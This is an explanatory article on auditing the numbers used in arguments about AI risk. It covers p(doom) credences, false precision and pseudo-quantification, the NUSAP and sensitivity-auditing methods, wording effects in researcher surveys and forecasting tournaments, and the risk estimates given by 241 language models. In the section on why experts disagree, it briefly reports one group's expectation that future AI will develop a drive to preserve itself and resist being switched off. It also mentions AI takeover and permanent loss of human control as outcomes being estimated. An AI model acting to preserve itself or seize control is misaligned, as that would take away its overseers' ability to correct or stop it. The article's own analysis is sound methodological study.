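# Auditing Pseudo-Quantitative Models and False Precision in Arguments About AI Risk

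## What an audit of a numerical claim checks

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and about how soon powerful systems will arrive, often rest on numbers, such as a probability of human extinction, a year in which machines will match humans, a score on an index, or a threshold that a model must not cross. Some of these figures come from counting or measuring, while others began as someone's judgement and had arithmetic applied afterwards. An audit of a numerical claim checks what the figure means, where it came from, how fragile it is and what could refute it. A poor result is a reason to rely less on the number, but it does not show that the danger is small or the technology distant.

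Two figures from 2026 illustrate the problem. Liam Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, worked out his p(doom), meaning his probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster (the exact event varies with the speaker). He put probabilities on eleven reasons why doom might not happen and multiplied his way to 42.22%. Then he pulled that figure towards the 0.88% that superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, gave for an AI catastrophe by 2050. He put 60% of the weight on them:

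0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42

The sum is correct. Robins also says that the 60% is "largely arbitrary", and that he settled on it to have a headline number.

Alan Thompson, a consultant and AI enthusiast, keeps a running percentage of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a machine that performs at the level of an average human, including physically. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (2026) stood at 96% in November 2025 and at 99% in September 2026, when Thompson wrote that the final 1% was for fine motor assembly, such as building flat-pack furniture. In October he logged a new learning method as one of the last missing pieces, and in November he noted that robots' sense of temperature and texture was still an open problem. The figure stayed at 99% from September to November, and Thompson did not assign a point value to any milestone in his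 notes.

### Frequencies, model outputs and credences

A percentage can report a frequency, which is a share of cases that somebody could count. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who went through parish death records in 1662 and found that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. But a past rate is not automatically a chance. The statistician Philip Stark illustrates this with two groups of 100 people. In the first group, one person will die next year, and in the second, one person is named Philip. The rate is 1% in both, but "what is the chance that it is you?" is a silly question in the second group. In the first, the answer depends on how the person who dies is selected. If the selection is by lot, the chance is 1%, but if someone shoots the tallest person,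 no chance is involved.

A percentage can also be the output of a model. Stark (2022), in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, treats such a probability as a commitment that data can contradict. The usual model of a fair coin implies how often heads and tails should follow one another, and long experiments have contradicted this model by showing that a tossed coin lands on the side it started from about 51% of the time. Many models are never tested this way. Stark also warns that a model that turns rates into probabilities must have assumed randomness somewhere. The simulation behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, produced probabilities of this kind for arrival dates.

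The remaining sense is credence, a degree of belief that a person expresses as a probability. Every p(doom) is a credence. Stark criticizes credences by quoting the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who complained that you cannot tell from a credence of one half whether the speaker has no information, has not bothered to think, or is about to toss a fair coin. Stark allows that credences may be useful for placing one's own bets, but sees no reason to give weight to another person's. Robins takes the other side of this old dispute and thinks that probabilities for one-off events make good sense.

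A credence can be an honest report of what an informed person thinks, but a listener may mistake it for a frequency or for the output of a tested model. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose 10% to 20% appears in many news stories, has tried to prevent that confusion. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) repeats his remark that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

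### Precision, accuracy and calibration

Suppose a weather forecaster says that tomorrow's high will be 21.37°C, and it turns out to be 15°C. Her forecast was precise but inaccurate. A forecast of 13 to 17°C would have been accurate, though less precise. She also gives a 30% chance of rain. One day's weather cannot show whether 30% was a good estimate, but a few years of forecasts and outcomes can. If it rained on about 30% of the days when she gave a 30% chance, she is well calibrated at that level.

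Precision is the easiest of these to achieve, since it takes only more digits. Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, compare precise but inaccurate figures to the shots of a marksman with a faulty sight, which cluster tightly but well away from the bullseye. In most policy questions, they add, the true value can't be observed. Confidence then has to come from experience with the method that produced the figure. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against the weather every day, but there is no series of outcomes against which to check estimates of human extinction risk.

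False precision means stating a figure more exactly than its evidence allows. Axios gives the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's p(doom) as 99.99%, and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives it as 99.999999%. The first implies a one in 10,000 chance of survival and the second one in 100 million. No evidence about AI could justify choosing one over the other. Similarly, Robins's 2025 article put his p(doom) at 3.38%, but he moved from 3% to 8% in about an hour in the conversation that Shapira published as *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*.

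Pseudo-quantification, a different fault from false precision, is giving a guess or a value judgement the form of a measurement or calculation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use the word for speculation about extinction that is presented to governments as a percentage. Stark coined "quantifauxcation" for assigning a meaningless number and then concluding that it must mean something because it is a number. Rounding does not fix this, because "about 10%" can still pass for a finding when it was a hunch, even though it has no false precision. Often a guess is mistaken for a finding only after other people repeat it. Hinton gave his figure as a gut feeling, but three citations later a reader sees it presented as an expert estimate.

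Rough numbers can still be useful. Robins and Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show on AI risk, found where they disagreed because each had to give a number. On the claim that greater intelligence brings moral goodness, Robins said 30% and Shapira 2%, so they argued about that and moved quickly past claims on which their numbers were close. Rough numbers can also be open to correction. The estimate in early 2020 that roughly 1% of Covid-19 infections were fatal was crude but very useful, and Cosmos Institute points out that hospital data would soon have shown that an epidemiologist who said 10% was wrong.

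### Three older methods

Researchers in other fields faced these problems long before AI researchers did. *The NUSAP Categories* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1990) sets out a notation for the uncertain figures that scientists give policymakers. It is named for the five things it records about each figure, which are numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread describes inexactness, which ordinary error bars also cover. According to guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, assessment and pedigree add information about unreliability and ignorance.

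In the version by Costanza and colleagues, pedigree consists of three scores from 0 to 4. The first is for theory, from bare assertion (0) to established theory with many validation tests (4). The second is for data, from pure guesses to controlled experiments, and the third is for how widely other experts accept the result. The assessment, or grade, is the average of the three scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. As an example, Costanza and colleagues wrote a forecast of 1.6 to 4.5°C of global warming over forty years as 3°C, ±50%, with a grade of 0.5.

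The same five fields apply to an AI claim. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on existential risks. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100.

| Field | What goes in it | Entry for this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The figure itself | 3 |
| Unit | What the figure counts | Per cent credence in human extinction from AI by 2100; median of AI experts, late 2022 |
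| Spread | How inexact it is | Middle half of the experts: 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48 |
| Assessment | Overall grade, 0 to 1 | 0.3 |
| Pedigree | Theory, data, acceptance, each 0 to 4 | 0, 1, 2 |

The pedigree scores are judgements, and another reader could defend slightly different ones. Theory gets 0 because, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's reading of the participants' written reasons, they were not using quantitative models of how a disaster would come about. Data gets 1, the score for educated guesses. Acceptance gets 2, the score for competing schools, because the median superforecaster in the same tournament said 0.38%. The total is 3 out of 12, or 0.3 to the single digit that the method permits. Raising the theory score to 1 would give the same rounded grade. The spread measures disagreement between people and leaves out how unsure each of them was.

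Costanza and colleagues also give rules for carrying grades through a calculation. When numbers are multiplied, the product takes the lowest grade among them, so a result that depends on one guess is graded as a guess even if the other inputs were measured well. They warn that the grade is a suggestive index, not a measured quantity. Reporting a grade of 0.27 would therefore be an example of the false precision that the notation is meant to expose.

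NUSAP describes a figure. Sensitivity auditing examines the model that produced it and the use that people make of it. Ordinary sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see how much its output changes. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, extend this to the whole path from assumption to policy debate. Their title comes from a character in an Italian novel who objects to a priest confusing him with Latin, and their first rule is to watch for mathematics in the same role. The other six tell the auditor to:

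- hunt for hidden assumptions;
- notice when modellers have shrunk the uncertainty of the inputs to keep the output from dissolving;
- find the sensitive assumptions before a critic does;
- aim for transparency;
- make sure that the sums address the right question;
- vary all the assumptions together, since shaking one ladder at a time does not test a scaffold.

One of their cases shows why the search for assumptions comes so early. A Dutch public health institute had calculated, at a ministry's request, that overhead power lines add 0.4 to 0.5 cases of childhood leukaemia a year in the Netherlands. Reviewers later identified 35 assumptions behind the figure. The one they ranked first was that the lines' electromagnetic fields cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had asked the institute to assume. The most influential assumptions tended to have the weakest pedigree. The most troublesome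 were already built into numbers that the institute had taken from other disciplines, so someone could have checked every step of its arithmetic and missed them.

*Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), by the economist Paul Romer, defines mathiness as writing that mixes words and symbols as real mathematical theory does, but links them so loosely that a claim can shift from one meaning to another. Romer's example of good practice is the word "capital" in Robert Solow's growth theory, which matched a variable in the equations, a line in the national accounts, and machines that anyone could observe. His bad example is "location", an input to production in a paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott. It has no unit and refers to nothing observable, yet the paper makes a country's supply of it proportional to population. Romer asks whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much location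 as a five-year-old child. He does not count honest mistakes in a proof as mathiness. He suspects that mathiness has factional motives, which is harder to show, but his test of the link between word and symbol works whatever the author's motives were.

### Seven questions

These methods were designed with wetlands, power lines and economic growth in mind. The list below combines their requirements and adds questions about track record and about decisions, which matter a great deal for forecasts. It appears in this form in none of them.

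1. Are the variables defined? Two readers should be able to apply a term in the same way, with a unit and, for a forecast, a deadline. Robins averages his own chance of doom with a survey figure for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, which is a different event. Thompson defines his destination but not his scale, so nobody can say what one per cent of the way consists of.

2. Where did each input come from? Somebody measured it, derived it, asked people for it or chose it. In Robins's sum the 0.88% comes from a 2026 survey, the 42.22% from his own eleven judgements, and the 60% from nowhere in particular, as he admits.

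3. Does the formula follow from the argument? Robins argues that he should move some way towards people who forecast better than he does. That does not settle how to average. He could have averaged log-odds, a scale on which going from 1% to 2% is about as big a step as going from 33% to 50%. The same 60% weight would then have given him about 4.9%. In 2025 he used another formula again, which cut 37.5% to 3.38%, and he now considers it a mistake. Putting the old 37.5% through the new formula yields 15.5%. So of the 14 points by which his p(doom) rose in a year, about 12 come from the change of method and about 2 from his revised view of the eleven claims.

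4. How far does the output move when the inputs move? With 80% of the weight on the superforecasters, as Robins says he had it the year before, the answer is 9.1%; with 40% it is 25.7%. Swapping their 2050 figure for their 2100 one (2.4%) barely matters, and gives 18.3%. Saltelli and colleagues borrow a standard from the economist Edward Leamer, who calls a conclusion sturdy only if a believable range of assumptions leads to a usefully narrow range of answers. Robins's 17.42% does not meet it, and he says himself that his error bars are wide.

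5. What observation would count against it? If someone's p(doom) is 30%, Cosmos Institute objects, neither survival nor disaster would prove them wrong. The same is true of a 30% chance of rain on a single day, but there the forecaster will be back tomorrow with another. For a one-off event the auditor has to look for intermediate predictions that could fail. Thompson's countdown has one, since a robot will either assemble the furniture or not. His autumn notes mention nothing that would send the figure down.

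6. Has the source a track record on similar questions? The difficulty is in "similar". Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year, and nobody would start preparing. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July, and Robins cites the miss as a reason to lean on them less. Scoring rules, formulas that grade a probability forecast once the outcome is known, can put a figure on such a record where outcomes exist.

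7. Does any decision depend on the exact figure? Robins thinks the risk deserves serious attention from policymakers whatever one's p(doom), and he and Shapira discussed policies that would be worth having at any level of it. For that purpose "somewhere between 5% and 25%" does everything that 17.42% does. It is otherwise when a law takes effect at a stated number, or when somebody multiplies a small probability by the value of all future lives. There a modest change in one chosen input can reverse the conclusion.

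## Which outcome is being estimated, and how wording changes the answer

A person who says "my p(doom) is 10%" hasn't specified what counts as doom, by what date, from what cause, or what they expect governments and companies to do in the meantime. Doom may mean that every human dies. It may also mean disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their future, or takeover, in which AI systems seize power, whatever they do with it afterwards. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds variants in which AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after somebody builds AGI, or soon after somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

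These variants depend on different questions. To estimate the chance of death within ten years, you need a view on whether today's language models can lead to AGI at all. You can skip that question if you are estimating the chance of death given superintelligence, but you have to ask how hard it would be to make a superintelligent system pursue the goals its makers intended.

A reader's comment under the essay shows how two people can agree about a risk without noticing. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, using "doom" to mean human disempowerment. Bob thinks disempowerment is 95% likely but accepts it for the sake of progress. He takes "doom" to mean extinction, so he answers 5%, and Alice concludes that he thinks humans are very unlikely to lose control.

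The reverse also happens. Take three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, who all say 10%. Ana worries that an AI will kill everyone by 2100. She puts 80% on governments preventing this with a ban on superintelligence, and thinks the odds are even if they fail, which gives 0.2 × 50% = 10%. Ben doubts that superintelligence will ever exist and gives it a 5% chance. If it did exist, he sees a 10% chance that humans would end up alive but powerless. Chloe gives no weight to AI systems with plans of their own. She fears that terrorists will use a chatbot to design a pathogen. With their conditions written out, the three claims are:

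- Ana: there is a 10% chance that an AI acting against its makers' wishes kills every human by 2100. Without a ban on superintelligence the chance is 50%.
- Ben: if anyone ever builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance that humans permanently lose control of their future to it. The chance that both things happen is 0.5%.
- Chloe: if companies go on releasing models without restrictions on biology, there is a 10% chance that a pandemic made with AI's help kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.

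If someone asked all three for the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, Ana would say 10%, Ben less than 0.5%, and Chloe close to zero. Ana wants the ban, Chloe wants controls on what models reveal about pathogens, and Ben would spend the money on something else. The average of their original answers is 10%, but it is not the probability of any event.

Survey estimates of AI risk can vary widely depending on which event the question describes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed a standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period, the median probability by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid.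 By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. A headline writer could therefore report either 62% or 1% from the same panel's forecasts for 2050.

A word like "optimist" means little until the event is defined. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist and put her p(doom) at about 15%. That is far below Yampolskiy's 99.99% but about 40 times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

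### Yudkowsky's objections and his alternative

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, wishes people would stop using p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reasons along with a long argument among readers. He writes that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading AI timelines at parties, only for them to start trading p(doom) instead. He has five objections:

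1. The chance of doom depends on what people do, so a useful figure has to state the actions that it assumes.
2. People with the same number may have wildly different models of how things work.
3. Intuitions about doom are rough log-odds at best, and forcing them into numbers may distort them.
4. Most people lack the basic training in calibration and prediction markets that they would need to state such a number meaningfully.
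5. In practice the number works as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the underlying facts.

Speakers can deal with the missing actions by writing the claim out, as Ana, Ben and Chloe did. That helps less with the differences in models, since two people can agree on the event, the date and the conditions and still reach 10% through incompatible reasoning. The complaints about intuition and training also apply to many other probabilities, such as the chance of a war. They are reasons to give a range, as the post's author recommends. The author also recommends separating the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques from the risk all things considered.

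Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. Several readers found this no clearer. One asked whether he meant a United Nations treaty, American regulation, or a plan that somehow enters the heads of the top 20 people at the top 20 laboratories. Another pointed out that policies lower the probability of extinction rather than eliminate it, so the question needs to specify whether the target is 50%, 10% or 1%. A third compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France within 50 years.

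A more sympathetic reader tried to fix the question by asking which policy would make you stop regarding extinction from AI as civilization's top priority, or close to it. That version is easier to answer, but the answer now depends on how bad the world's other problems are, so two people with identical views about AI could answer it differently.

Other readers defended the number itself. One thought it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate of the risk of AI takeover, though he finds numbers most valuable when they are conditional on how hard AI proves to control and which safeguards people adopt. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the question as a quick way to find a disagreement, much as Robins and Shapira used it. If an employee of an AI company says 80%, the essay's author would talk about what people in that position should do. If the employee says less than 1%,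 the author would explain the situation, inferring that the employee probably doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways".

That inference illustrates Yudkowsky's astrology complaint rather well. Many of the superforecasters who gave less than 1% had spent four months debating the arguments with specialists. A low estimate can reveal that two people disagree without revealing which of them is unfamiliar with the arguments.

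### The AI Impacts surveys

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading conferences and journals in the previous year, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 replies.

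To test how much wording matters, the survey gave each participant one of three extinction questions, chosen at random. Nearly all participants also answered a more general question, in which they assumed that human-level AI will exist and divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The last column below comes from the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025).

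| Event in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run impact of human-level AI is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

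Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause the disaster, so disaster from loss of control cannot be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general. Yet the researchers who read about loss of control gave higher answers on average. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Naming a particular cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

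The general question assumes that human-level AI exists, which ought to raise the estimate, and "extremely bad" ought to include extinction. Its mean was nevertheless the lowest of the four, even though the respondents were largely the same. People seem to assign less probability to the worst outcome when they divide 100% among five outcomes than when they are asked about it directly.

Researchers' answers also varied widely around the median of 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, looked at the individual answers to the question about AI advances in general and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

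The survey's 5% figure covers disempowerment as well as extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 all reported it, in one way or another, as the chance researchers saw of AI wiping out humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, warns that participants may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction. Some participants named other disasters in their written comments.

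#### Tasks and occupations

The surveys' dates depend even more on wording. Grace and colleagues asked some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

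In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart. In the 2022 survey, they were 104 years apart (2060 and 2164).

Grace and colleagues do not know why people gave later dates for the automation of all occupations than for the automation of all tasks. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, participants had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem more distant. Some participants may also have pictured companies actually replacing their workers, despite instructions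 not to.

A third variation was in the form of the answer. Half of the participants gave the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of the milestone, and the other half gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 or 40 years. For high-level machine intelligence, people who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Quoting the familiar 2047 as the date that AI researchers expect therefore means choosing one wording of the milestone over another and averaging two answers that differ by a factor of two.

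#### The people who did not reply

Only 15% of the invited researchers took the survey. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the results in pictures, objected that many researchers unconcerned about the risk may never have opened the survey.

Grace has answers to part of this. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. The median was also 5% among participants who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which makes it hard to attribute the figure to campaigners. Women and people who had studied in Asia replied less often than average, but correcting for the low response from the Asian-educated group would raise the risk estimate.

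These results don't show what the 85% who did not respond think, and their answers could change the median. On the general question, 42% of respondents gave less than 5% to an extremely bad outcome. If 52% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the median for all the researchers would drop below 5%. A ten-percentage-point difference between respondents and nonrespondents is quite possible.

Even if every researcher who didn't respond would have answered zero, the participants who gave 5% or more would still make up about 8% of everyone invited. That is enough to refute the idea that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe, which is one of the two uses Grace claims for the survey. The other is to tell governments what informed people guess, since governments have to act on guesses anyway.

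In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results of the 2024 round were coming soon. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as his comparison in November 2026.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Wording can't explain all of the disagreement, because people also differ widely when they answer an identical question. The 3% and 0.38% medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A summary by Hadshar swaps these two numbers, which must be a mistake because 88 superforecasters answered the question on AI extinction.) The participants worked through four stages, partly in teams, with cash prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Forecasters answered the same question, giving a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

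| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

Grace and colleagues report these intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the actual answers and recalculating the median. The intervals measure how much the median depends on who happened to take part. For the AI experts, the top of the interval is 20 times the bottom. So the often-quoted 3% is an imprecise estimate even of what AI experts believed in 2022, apart from whether they were right.

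The experts were also more pessimistic about other dangers. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The gap therefore partly reflects a general difference in outlook, not just a disagreement about AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organizers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine to produce a consensus, but this did not happen. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute later recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular. Its *Results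 from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group 0.12%, a ratio of about 170.

Different starting assumptions may account for much of this disagreement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off, and the other sees future AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety terms.

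Field suggests that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. They may, but people also skip literature that they already find implausible, and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism or results from it. Sceptics in the XPT heard the arguments at length, which is evidence that their scepticism isn't simply due to a lack of information. The tournament's short-term results don't settle the matter either, because the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

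### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest wording effect on record comes from a side experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with members of the public. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a critical forum post, reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

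The post's arithmetic is right. Five per cent is 1 in 20, and 15 million divided by 20 is 750,000, or nearly six orders of magnitude. But the post describes a question about human extinction in general, whereas Grace and colleagues describe an experiment about risks from AI and add that the respondents were college graduates.

People in the "1 in X" group also saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Those examples may have caused most of the difference in answers by suggesting what sort of number a sensible person would write. To separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the answer format, the institute would need four groups: percentages and "1 in X", each with and without examples.

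Neither number looks like a belief that anybody held beforehand, so the smaller one shouldn't be treated as the considered one. Taken literally, 1 in 15 million makes the end of humanity 50 times less likely than the lightning death in the example, and 5% makes it 15,000 times more likely, but few people are likely to have had either comparison in mind.

AI Impacts doubts that the effect carries over to its own surveys. A researcher who means one in a million but feels they must enter a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher answers than the rest. If reflection had the same effect as the examples, their answers should have moved towards tiny numbers. These are fair points about a group that uses probabilities at work. Giving AI researchers the "1 in X" version would be an easy way to test whether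 the effect carries over, but nobody seems to have done it.

### Asking 241 language models

Kauk put the AI Impacts question about AI advances in general, word for word, to 241 large language models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offers, each time giving a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. At the default settings, the median probability was 10.0% and the mean 10.2%. The middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

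Part of that contrast comes from the method, because each model's figure is an average over several runs, which reduces noise, while each researcher answered once. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers. Based on Kauk's reliability figures, single answers from the models would have had a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, so the models would still have agreed far more closely than the researchers did.

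If the 241 answers were independent estimates of the same quantity, their agreement would be impressive. The standard error of the mean would be 4.6 divided by the square root of 241, or about 0.3 points, and one could announce a risk of 10.2%, give or take 0.6. But that calculation assumes that the models' errors are unrelated, so that one model's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. When errors go in the same direction, they do not cancel. If any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n models carry only as much information as this number of independent ones:

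n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the 241 models provide about as much information as ten independent estimates, and at 0.5 only as much as two. Nobody can measure this correlation without knowing the right answer, but there are good reasons to expect it to be high. Developers trained the models on overlapping collections of text, which probably included the published expert surveys, and trained them to behave in similar ways. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. He concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written. Averaging the models' 10% with the researchers' answers may therefore count the researchers' views twice.

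Two of Kauk's findings could mean that models do more than repeat published estimates. A typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) gave an estimate of 7.0%, compared with 13.2% for one priced at $16, and expensive models tend to be more capable. Newer models' estimates were also closer together, though no higher. Better models may draw on more knowledge of what AI can do, but they may equally have absorbed more of the same writing about AI risk, and newer models may share more training data. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding the published estimates from a model's training and seeing whether it still gives the same answer.

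## What evidence can support a probability of AI catastrophe

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at "greater than 10 percent", according to Fortune (2026). In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster could justify such a figure to a government by pointing to how often similar things have happened, by deriving it from a theory, or by asking the government to trust the forecaster's judgement. They argue that extinction from AI has no useful record of similar cases and no adequate theory. That leaves judgement, and they don't think a government should act on unsupported judgement.

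### Past frequencies

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Those similar drivers are the reference class. No class is uniquely correct, since the insurer could use everyone in the same city or only people of the same age. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. In an example that Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters, a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency.

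People have tried to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe from the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether humans would lose control of it.

An estimate of extinction risk based on past survival can depend heavily on which centuries you count. Laplace's rule of succession says that if something has failed to happen in all of n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, which gives about a 0.03% chance of extinction in the next. If you count only centuries in which humans had computers, there has been at most one, which gives 33%. If you count only centuries with superintelligent machines, there have been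 none, which gives 50%. The highest estimate is about 1,500 times the lowest, and the formula provides no basis for choosing which centuries to count.

Sceptics make this choice too. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the base rate of human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. But anyone alive to check the record will find no human extinction in it, however large the risk was. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, call this effect an anthropic shadow and warn that it makes catastrophes that leave no observers look rarer than they are. The record also contains no superintelligent machines, so it provides no evidence about whether they would be harmless or deadly.

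### Theories, and the example of asteroids

A good theory can supply a probability without a long record of past events. Narayanan and Kapoor retell a story in which Sherlock Holmes works out that a thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them, and so puts his chance of catching the thief at exactly two-thirds.

Outside fiction, their best case is the risk from asteroids, which can be estimated from both observation and theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. From nuclear weapons test data and a few physical assumptions, they calculate the energy an impact would need to cause a global catastrophe by raising enough dust to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. The risk is the frequency of impacts at that energy. Rowe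 and Beard quote a figure of this kind for an extinction-level impact, 1 in 10 million per year, or about 1 in 100,000 per century. Anyone who doubts it can separately dispute the impact count, the relation between energy and frequency, or the dust calculation.

Extrapolating from small events to large ones is not enough by itself to support a probability of AI catastrophe. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, extrapolates from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. The data cover three orders of magnitude, and extending the pattern another seven, to the whole human race, gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. The blogger advises readers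 not to take this number very seriously.

The exponent, which sets how quickly large attacks become rarer, also varied between 1.5 and 3 during those 50 years. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(7 × 1.5), or about 30 billion. Extrapolation works better for asteroids because the physics stays the same, while attackers change their tactics.

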